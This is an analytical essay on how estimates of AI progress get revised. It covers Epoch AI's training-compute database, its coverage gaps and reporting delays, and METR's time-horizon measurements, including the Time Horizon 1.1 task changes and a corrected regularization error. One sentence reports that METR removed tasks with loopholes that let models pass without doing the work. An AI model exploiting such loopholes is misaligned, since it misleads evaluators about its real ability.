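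The total rose by 9, from 24 to 33. Twelve models on the list came out in 2025, so retroactive changes must have lowered the count for earlier years by a net 3. Epoch may have removed more than three older models and added others, and it may have dropped some because staff changed which versions they counted separately. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, and dating it from the preview would raise the first two figures in the last column to 22 and 30.

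The revision affects the apparent pace of releases. Four models had passed the threshold by the end of 2023, so the earlier count implies 20 in 2024, or 1.7 a month, which agrees with the figure of roughly two a month in Epoch AI's summary. The later list has only 17 models from 2024, or 1.4 a month, and 12 from the first five months of 2025, or 2.4 a month. The pace in early 2025 was therefore about 45% higher than the earlier figure for 2024, but about 70% higher than the revised one.

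The count of 33 is uncertain. Eight of the models have no compute figure, and Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Another six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, although Inflection-2's developer reported its figure. If Epoch had overestimated Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro by the average factor of 2.2, both would fall below the threshold. If all 22 uncertain models were above it, the count would be 55.

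A similar revision may have occurred at 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Manning reported two models above that level in April 2025. Of the models released by then, only xAI's Grok-3 has an estimate that high in the mid-2025 list. The other model may have a lower estimate in that list, or none.

### When better coverage looks like a trend

A curator who searches harder in one area will find more models there, whether or not developers are releasing more. Epoch AI says it worked specifically to improve its coverage of Chinese models, which are harder for its team to find because the documents are in Chinese. It analyzed all models rather than only notable ones, because Chinese models had been less likely to qualify as notable.

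Suppose 100 large models come out every year and 30 of them are Chinese. Each year the curators find 90% of the other 70, or 63 models. They find 40% of the Chinese models released in the first year and 80% of those released a few years later. The database then contains 12 Chinese models for the first year and 24 for the later one, so the Chinese share appears to rise from 16% to 28% while the true share stays at 30%.

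*Data on AI Models* reports that China developed a quarter of known large-scale models and that its share has been growing. Much of that growth may be real, but some may reflect less complete coverage of older Chinese models. Comparing vintages would help to separate the two. If a later vintage adds many Chinese models from 2021 and 2022, the rise shown in the earlier vintage was partly an effect of coverage. However, if the curators searched only for recent Chinese models, the error would remain in every vintage. Epoch considers the problem small for trends in frontier compute, since the largest models are hard to miss.

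The rise in yearly model counts across the whole database reflects both growth in the field and a more thorough search. Malik's file has 217 models from 2022, 520 from 2023 and 946 from 2024, which Malik describes as exponential growth in AI model publication. But in fall 2023 Epoch was also planning to add 1,000 systems, and it now runs an automated search for new models every week.

### Correcting for late entries

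The database usually has too few models for the most recent dates. In Malik's file, the number of models falls by 43% from 2024 to 2025. *Historical Baseline* (2026), an automated analysis of the notable models file, found that only two models from 2026 had a compute estimate as of May 2 that year. Kumar and Manning knew of this problem and fitted their forecast to data from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024.

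Epoch found evidence of the reporting delay by comparing two vintages of its database. In May 2025, its count of notable models with known compute showed a slight decline after 2021. A snapshot from a year before showed the decline starting in an earlier year. A real decline would have started in the same year in both vintages, whereas a decline caused by reporting delay starts later as missing models are added. Epoch attributed the decline mostly to incomplete coverage but did not rule out a real one.

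Delays can make a compute trend look too steep or too flat. A large commercial model can count as notable on its release day because of its cost, while a small academic one may take years to gather enough citations. If the small models are missing, average compute in the newest years looks too high and the trend too steep. But the largest developers have become more secretive, so their models may enter the database without a compute figure. This lowers the end of a frontier trend until Epoch adds estimates, as it did for GPT-4o.

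Epidemiologists face a similar problem when reports of new infections arrive days or weeks late. They use the delays in past reports to estimate how many recent cases are still missing. The table below uses invented numbers to apply this method to a model database. It shows how many models from each quarter the curators had entered by the end of that quarter and one, two and three quarters later.

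| Release quarter | Same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Quarter 2 | 44 | 77 | 99 | – |
| Quarter 3 | 42 | 75 | – | – |
| Quarter 4 | 40 | – | – | – |

The latest counts for the four quarters are 100, 99, 75 and 40, which looks like a collapse. The correction starts with the typical growth between columns. For the first two columns, the analyst adds up the quarters that have both values and divides:

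(70 + 77 + 75) / (40 + 44 + 42) = 1.76.

The same calculation gives 1.29 for the next step and 1.11 for the last. The expected final count for quarter 4 is therefore 40 × 1.76 × 1.29 × 1.11, or about 101. The corrected series is 100, 110, 107 and 101, with no collapse.

The newest figure is the least certain because it has the largest correction. If the first count of 40 varies as random counts usually do, the final figure has a 95% range of about 70 to 130, even if the growth factors are exactly right. The method assumes that delays stay the same. If a new automated search let the curators enter 60 models in quarter 4 instead of 40, with no increase in releases, the formula would predict 151 and show a false surge. The method also ignores anything added after the third quarter, even though a model that qualifies through citations may become notable many years after its release.

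To use the method on Epoch's database, an analyst needs to know when each entry first appeared. According to DataHub's *API Access*, which describes a March 2026 copy of the database, the frontier file records when staff created each entry, but the file of all models records only when each entry was last modified. Saved copies of the database could supply the missing dates. They would also show when a model became notable, which may be long after staff created its entry.

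Correcting a compute trend takes a further step, because large and small models enter the database after different delays. An analyst could estimate the delays for each group separately, then weight each recent entry by its group's expected final count divided by the group's current count. This can correct the average compute of recent models, but not a list of the top 5, which depends on the compute of particular models that may still be missing.

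## The growth of training compute, estimated again and again since 2018

Estimates of how fast training compute grows have ranged from 2.3 to 11.5 times a year, although they cover overlapping years and share many of the same models. Some researchers report a yearly growth factor, g, and others a doubling time of d months. The conversion is

g = 2^(12/d)

so a doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of 11.5 times a year.

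### Fifteen systems from 2012 to 2017

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave a doubling time of 3.4 months for the largest training runs since 2012. OpenAI had revised this figure. The post earlier gave 3.5 months, or growth of 10.8 times a year, when the research group AI Impacts copied its opening.

An updated version of OpenAI's post, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, describes its sample of 15 as well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and disclosed enough to estimate it. OpenAI aimed to estimate the compute for each result within a factor of 2 or 3 but gave no uncertainty interval for the growth rate. It later added results from 1959 to 2012, when compute doubled about every two years, or grew 1.4 times a year. The break between slow and fast growth therefore falls in 2012, which is also where the two samples meet.

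The post's best-known number is a 300,000-fold increase in compute. Carey (2018) explains in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that this is the increase from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go.

### The three eras of the 2022 paper

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. A milestone had to advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. Systems from 2020 onwards were too new for that test, so the researchers used their own judgment. They also left out a few systems with unusually little compute.

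Training compute doubled every 21.3 months (a factor of 1.5 a year) across the 19 systems from before 2010, and every 5.6 months (a factor of 4.4 a year) across the 98 systems from 2010 onwards.

Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 as the start of the deep-learning era based on the history of the field. By then, researchers commonly trained large models on graphics chips, a few deep networks had achieved highly competitive results, and speech recognition was moving to deep learning. They saw no jump in the data and did not fit a broken line to find the date. Many accounts start the era with AlexNet in 2012 instead, which changes the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

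They dated the third era, of large-scale models, from AlphaGo Fan in late 2015. They first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then looked for a rule that would reproduce the choice. The rule uses

z = (log C − m) / s

where C is a model's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log compute among models published within two years of it. A model from 2016 or later counts as large-scale if z is above 0.76. The 16 models in the main large-scale fit doubled their compute every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3 times a year, about half as fast as the rest.

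Sevilla and colleagues suggested that large companies had started to spend far more than earlier trends implied. They cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 raised the number of large-scale models in a related fit from 20 to 32 and the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The slow growth therefore did not depend much on the threshold, but the researchers said they were not confident in the division itself.

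A rule based on z also depends on how many small models the curators have found. Suppose five models have log₁₀ compute of 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23. The model at 22 has a z of 0.63 and is not classed as large-scale. If the curators add another model at 19, the mean falls, and the model at 22 becomes large-scale because its z rises to 0.82, although its compute has not changed.

### The revision of 2024

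Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98. It found that training compute for all notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, close to the earlier estimate of 4.4, and concluded that the trend had held.

Epoch dropped the z rule and defined frontier models as those in the top 10 by compute at release. It considered this rule simpler and less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. The new frontier group covers the whole period from 2010, so there is no separate large-scale trend starting in 2015. Compute in this group grew by a factor of 5.3 a year, faster than for notable models in general, whereas compute in the 2022 large-scale group had grown more slowly than in the rest.

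Part of the earlier result held up, in that a line with a bend still fitted the frontier data much better than a straight one. The best estimate for the date of the bend was January 2018, and growth after it was 4.2 times a year. The interval for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019, but Epoch labels it 80% in one place and 90% in another. Epoch tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small for the hardware available, so they could grow quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

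Epoch left AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master out of this fit because most of their compute went into simulated games. Including them lowered the estimated growth rate after the bend to 3.3 times a year.

The same search on all notable models found an acceleration in December 2018, to 5.6 times a year. But a straight line scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, and the interval for the date ran from November 2013 to October 2023. Someone who reported only the best-fitting dates would have found both a slowdown and an acceleration in the same database in the same year.

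In Epoch's separate analysis of language models, growth in the training compute of the top 10 slowed to a factor of about 5 a year around mid-2020, when language models caught up with the largest models of other kinds. Epoch's later frontier estimates mostly cover language models since 2020.

### The estimates in one unit

The 2018 estimate below is from OpenAI, the two 2022 estimates are from Sevilla and colleagues, and the rest are from Epoch. The 2022 estimates have 95% intervals, and the later ones have 90% intervals.

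| Estimate | Models | Selection | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 | Well known, much compute for their time | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | None |
| 2022 | 98 | Milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 3.8–5.3 |
| 2022 | 16 | Large-scale models | Late 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 1.6–2.9 |
| 2024 | 333 | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| 2024 | Top 10 at release | Frontier models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
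| 2024 | Top 10 at release | Frontier models without two AlphaGo programs | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Late 2025 | 428 | Notable models | 2010–September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2 |
| November 2026 | Top 5 at release | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6 |

The most recent estimate of growth in training compute, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 5, 2026), is 5 times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives the interval elsewhere on its site. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated growth since 2020 at 4.8 times a year. The 2026 page also reports that frontier compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Growth of that size takes 5.7 years at 5 times a year, so the fit probably ends in late 2025 or early 2026, months before the page was updated.

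Epoch AI gives two growth rates for the training compute of notable models on the same page, 4.4 times a year in the headline and 4.7 in the results table. The text probably comes from an older vintage than the table, because it describes a database of over 2,700 models, while Epoch AI already reported over 3,000 in September 2025, the month of the newest model in the table.

### How the old entries changed

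OpenAI published its calculations for some of its models, so readers can compare them with Epoch's late-2025 table. All figures are in FLOP, and a range means OpenAI used two methods.

| Model | 2018 estimate | Late-2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7–5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| VGG (2014) | 0.9–1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Seq2Seq (2014) | 7.3–8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| GNMT (2016) | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
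| Xception (2016) | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Neural architecture search (2016) | 1.9–2.8 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | About 1.4 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |

(The 2018 figure for AlphaGo Zero is 300,000 times the one for AlexNet.)

Most of the estimates barely moved, but AlphaGo Zero's fell by a factor of more than 200. An earlier Epoch AI survey of large models still put both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master above 10²³ FLOP. The late-2025 table lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The table includes no explanation for the change, but the most likely reason is that the new figures leave out the simulated games. The table may not count compute the same way for all such programs, since it lists three times as much for AlphaGo Lee, from 2016, as for AlphaGo Zero.

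With the new figure, compute grew 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, not 300,000-fold, and the doubling time rises from 3.3 to 5.8 months. OpenAI's growth rate still fits the largest runs until 2016. From AlexNet to GNMT, Google's translation system, recorded compute grew 14,000-fold in four years, doubling every 3.5 months.

The same revision removes a reported stall in compute growth. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, which argued that growth had nearly stopped after 2017, on the evidence that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In the late-2025 table, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much.

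Later data also weaken the case for a jump in training compute in late 2015. In the 2022 paper's chart of record-setting models, the record-holder before AlphaGo Fan was MSRA, an image model that used about a sixteenth as much compute by Epoch's present figures. Epoch has since added SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014, at 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. AlphaGo Fan, at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, now exceeds the previous record by only about a quarter. Companies' higher spending may still have produced a separate group of models.

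### Three causes of disagreement

New estimates can differ from old ones because they cover more years, because curators have added or re-estimated older models, or because researchers have changed the selection rule. Earlier sections made the same distinction between revisions and later observations for the output gap and productivity.

The effect of added years can be measured within a single vintage. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to their own data for roughly OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to DeepMind's AlphaZero in December 2017. Across the 31 models in that period, training compute grew an estimated 9.5 times a year, with an interval of 3.8 to 19.5. Extending the fit to February 2022 lowered the estimate to 4.3. On a logarithmic scale, the added years explain about four fifths of the gap between OpenAI's 11.5 and the later 4.3, and differences in the models and estimates used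 explain the rest.

The slowdown also reflects a drop in level between the two parts of the sample. A separate fit to the years after AlphaZero gives growth of 6.3 times a year, so both parts grow faster than the whole. The first line ends near 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts near 5 × 10¹⁹, which flattens a single line through all the data.

In Epoch's 2024 analysis, training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models when the data ended in June 2020. Adding the next four years of data raised the first estimate to 4.1 and lowered the second to 5.3.

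Measuring the effect of changes to old entries requires comparing vintages over the same period. The late-2025 table has 73 models from AlexNet to AlphaZero, compared with 31 in the 2022 data. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the 73 models' compute gives growth of 2.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.8. Growth in these years looked exceptionally fast in 2018 and 2022, but now looks slow. Adding the years after 2017 lowered estimated growth in the 2022 data, but raises it in the newer table, to 4.7 times a year over the full period.

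The revised AlphaGo figures explain little of this. Restoring the earlier values of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Master would raise growth only from 2.3 to 2.6 times a year. Small models have a larger effect. The table has nine language models below 10¹⁸ FLOP from September 2016 to the end of 2017, none of which appears in the 2022 paper's charts. Removing them raises growth to 3.9 times a year. Many small models late in a period can flatten a trend even if the largest training runs are growing quickly.

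It is harder to tell whether such models were added late under the old rule or added under a broader one. The criteria for milestone and notable models are similar, but both leave room for judgment about which results count.

The effect of selection rules is easier to measure, because Epoch applied several of them to the same data. From 2010 to May 2024, training compute for large-scale models grew 3.7 times a year under the old z rule and 5.3 times a year under the top-10 rule. The exact cutoff matters much less, since growth is between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year for every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20. Epoch found similar stability in a separate analysis of the top 5, 10 and 15. Its recent switch from the top 10 to the top 5 should therefore have had little effect on the trend.

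For some changes in the estimates, the published results do not fully separate the effect of adding new models from that of adding old ones. Estimated growth for notable models went from 4.4 to 4.1 and then to 4.7 times a year as Epoch added both. Refitting the trend using only models up to May 2024 from the late-2025 table would show how much of the last change came from newer models.

### Predictions and recorded compute

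The largest known training run in Epoch's data is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs may exist without a public estimate. The table projects training compute to July 2025 at each estimated growth rate, starting from the largest model the researchers knew of when they made the estimate.

| Growth rate | Starting model | Prediction for July 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
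| 2018: 11.5× | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2 × 10³¹ | 45,000 times too high |
| 2022, all models: 4.4× | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 times too low |
| 2022, large-scale: 2.3× | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 25 times too low |
| 2024, frontier since 2010: 5.3× | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 7.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 times too high |
| 2024, frontier since 2018: 4.2× | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | Almost exact |

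The test was easier for the 2024 rates, which had to hold for less than two years, than for OpenAI's, which had to hold for almost eight. OpenAI had also warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. Comparing the two rates from 2022 is more informative because they start from the same model. The overall trend predicted the largest runs far better than the trend fitted to large-scale models. Sevilla and colleagues had suspected that noise might make the large-scale trend look slow.

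The record for training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4. In 2024, Epoch checked its own growth rates by also starting from GPT-3. Extrapolating at 4 to 5 times a year gave 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, a range that includes Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. But Epoch had fitted those rates to data that included GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, it would have chosen a range of 3 to 7 times a year, which gives 0.7–7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

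The forecast depends on the starting value as well as the growth rate. Epoch's late-2025 table includes Google's FLAN 137B, from September 2021, at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the figure for Megatron-Turing NLG. FLAN is missing from the 2022 paper's charts. Extrapolating the overall 2022 trend from FLAN gives 6.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, which is slightly too high instead of too low.

Revised data can make OpenAI's forecast look accurate. Extrapolating OpenAI's growth rate from the 2018 figure for AlphaGo Zero gives 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at GPT-3's release date, about 270 times the 3.1 × 10²³ recorded for GPT-3. Extrapolating from the late-2025 figure for AlphaGo Zero gives 3.9 × 10²³, only a quarter above the recorded value. Nobody could have made the second forecast in 2018, because the lower starting value did not yet exist.

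## METR's time horizons: a new task suite and a corrected error

Researchers can redo a training-compute estimate years later from documents, but they have to run the model to measure its time horizon. METR has substantially revised its horizons twice, once by changing the tasks and once by correcting the calculation. By then, some of the older models were no longer available.

### From passes and fails to a time horizon

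METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 software and research tasks. For most tasks, METR times skilled professionals and sets the task's length to the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. Where it has no usable times, the length is an estimate. Each model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

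METR describes a model's chance of success on a task of length t with a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Suppose h is 60 minutes. If β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a 4-hour task. If β is 0.6, the chance reaches 80% only for tasks of about 6 minutes.

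Some tasks belong to families of similar ones. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a 95% interval, it repeatedly resamples families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve each time. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using the models that were state of the art, and converts the slope into a doubling time.

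### The update log as a record of vintages

METR's time-horizon page has a public log with 17 dated entries from March 2025 to May 2026. Each new measurement creates a new vintage, and the delay between a model's release and its measurement varies a lot.

| Model | Released | Added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | June 27, 2025 |
| o3 | April 2025 | April 16, 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | February 3, 2026 |
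| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | February 4, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | February 20, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | April 15, 2026 |

The delay in adding GPT-5.2 changed which model counted as the frontier, meaning the model with the longest time horizon so far. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made on January 14, 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. GPT-5.2 was already out, but METR had not yet added it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file on October 6, 2026: 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5. A chart drawn from that file therefore shows GPT-5.2 as the frontier on the day of Cotra's forecast.

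The log omits the largest revision, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR published on January 29, 2026. It also has no date for the addition of Claude Opus 4.1's value on the new tasks, which was missing in January but present by the time METR published its note on modelling assumptions. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears twice, in November 2025 and February 2026, presumably because METR measured it first on the old tasks and then on the new ones.

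The page also mixes vintages. Its FAQ gives GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours and 17 minutes, the estimate from before January 2026. However, METR keeps the data for both versions in a public repository, so analysts can recover many of the values missing from the log.

### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it altered another 53. The 102 tasks that carried over unchanged make up less than half of the new suite. Most of the removed and altered tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The added tasks came from HCAST, an existing collection of METR tasks, and had passed quality checks since the original paper.

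The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for strong models. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the original 14, and relied on estimated lengths for the rest.

METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and published these before-and-after figures for seven of them.

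| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 | 320 | +11% |

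Six of the seven new estimates lie within the old 95% intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new value of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower limit of 4.0. The horizon grew by 57% between the two versions of GPT-4 on the old tasks but by 3% on the new ones, so 2023 now looks almost flat and later growth looks more like a sudden change.

METR switched software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software, and the results below are in minutes.

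| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that most of the revision came from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and relatively little from the software. The table broadly supports this, but the exact split depends on whether the tasks or the software are changed first. The new tasks raise o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect. For GPT-4o, changing either the tasks or the software alone cuts the horizon by about a third, while changing both cuts it by only 46%.

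METR had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and thinks it likely that the new ones come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Part of the revision is therefore a change in what is being measured, much like BEA's decision to count software as investment. METR accepted the change because it considers the new suite better overall.

### Faster growth since 2023, but not since 2019

A line through two models shows how the revisions changed the trend. GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days apart. If their horizons are h₁ and h₂, the doubling time is

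986 / log₂(h₂/h₁).

The old horizons of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 give a doubling every 172 days, and the revised horizons of 3.5 and 320 minutes give one every 151 days. Most of the difference comes from the GPT-4 revision. Revising only GPT-4 gives 155 days, while revising only Opus 4.5 gives 167.

METR's fitted trends for several periods are below, with the same rates converted into yearly growth.

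| Models released since | Old doubling time | New doubling time | Old growth per year | New growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× | 17× |

The least-squares formula from the first section reproduces the change in METR's post-2023 trend. METR's announcement gives both old and new values for eight of the 14 re-estimated models: the seven in the earlier table and GPT-4o. Their revisions, measured in doublings, raise the slope by 0.59 doublings a year. Adding this to the old rate of 2.21 gives a doubling time of 131 days, the same as METR's. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the other six models and METR fitted the old and new trends to somewhat different sets of models.

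The trend since 2019 hardly moved because METR carried over the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Including these three models, each with a revision of zero, moves the average release date back from November 2024 to September 2023. The lowered GPT-4 values are then near the middle of the line, where they barely tilt it. The three old models are also so far from the average date that they make the slope formula's denominator eight times larger. The slope therefore rises by only 0.04 doublings a year, which shortens the doubling time from 196 days to about 191. The different selection of models could account for the remaining few days.

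The unchanged figure of 196 days is therefore weak evidence that the new tasks confirm the old long-run rate, because the points at the far end of the line are the old measurements. METR also found that a straight line fits the combined series slightly less well than it fitted the old series.

The new doubling time since 2023 is within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. The doubling time fell by about 20%, which METR describes as 20% more rapid progress, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

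The choice of starting year changed the estimated growth rate more than the new tasks did. METR's old estimates already implied growth of 10 times a year for models released since 2024. But some readers took the revision as news about AI itself. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant part of the update and put current growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024.

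### The penalty on steep curves

Until March 3, 2026, METR's code did not look for the most likely h and β. For each model it maximized

C·L − β²

where L is the weighted log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve fits the results, and C was 10. The second term is a form of regularization, a penalty that statisticians use to keep a fit from becoming too extreme. Here it penalized steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too shallow.

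This error affected weak and strong models in opposite ways. A shallower curve still has to match the model's overall success rate, so it roughly pivots around a point near the middle of the task suite. Let t₀ be the task length at that point and p₀ the model's success rate there. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

h = t₀ · [p₀/(1 − p₀)]^(1/β).

Suppose that t₀ is 30 minutes, and that a strong model succeeds on 80% of tasks of that length and a weak one on 20%. If the correct slope is 0.70, their horizons are 217 and 4.1 minutes. If the penalty lowers the slope to 0.65, they become 253 and 3.6 minutes. A shallower curve reaches 50% further from t₀, so the strong model's horizon, which is above t₀, rises, and the weak model's, which is below it, falls. In this invented example, the error raises the ratio between the two horizons from 52 to 71.

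The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. According to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record*, METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR published that estimate on February 20 and corrected it to 11 hours and 59 minutes on March 3.

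The interval kept changing afterwards. On March 5, Cotra gave it as 5.3 to 66 hours. By October, according to Metavert, the upper limit in the data file was 60.6 hours. The log has no entry explaining the change, but new random draws in the interval calculation might be enough to cause it.

For Opus 4.5, the correction seems to have undone most of the increase from the new tasks. Its horizon was 4.8 hours in December 2025, 5.3 in January 2026 and 4.9 in the October file. With GPT-4 still at 3.5 minutes, the October figure lengthens the two-model doubling time from 151 to 154 days, and any upward correction to GPT-4 would lengthen it further. METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 fell from 131 days in January to 129 in October, but METR added several models in between, so the difference does not show the effect of the correction.

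### Choosing tasks and choosing a curve

Alexander Barry, the analyst who described the error for METR, thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of statistical method. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. The choice of tasks can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, while reasonable alternative curves lower recent horizons by up to 35%.

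Barry's results for Opus 4.6 make the contrast look smaller. Each row below starts from the corrected fit and makes the change described.

| Change | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for all models | About 8.4 hours |
| Adjust for random errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that are not public | 7.2 hours |
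| Use only tasks that are not public and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, better performance counterintuitively produces a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. The logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, and there are few long tasks to keep it low at the other end. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

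Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, has the largest effect of any single change. Most of that effect comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The statistical method therefore matters nearly as much as the choice of tasks for a single model near the top of the range. Using the same slope for all models would also be easy to defend, because in Barry's tests this version best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this on 228 tasks and 26 models. The shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of their 12 measures.

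The revisions so far support Barry on the trend. The new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days, while the correction appears to have changed it by much less. Many errors in method also have little effect on the growth rate because they change all horizons by a similar proportion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

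Errors that depend on task length matter more to anyone looking for a break in the trend. In Barry's analysis, random errors in task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5 but may have inflated later ones, which would look like an acceleration. METR wrote in its January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons that it has no human completion times for most of the longer tasks, so if it has systematically misjudged their length, it could also have misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025. Using more skilled people to time the harder tasks could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this.

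Nguyen and Fithian found another irregularity lower on the scale when they let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the new tasks, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of an hour. Some of the rapid growth between them may therefore come from the uneven scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

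### Models that nobody can run again

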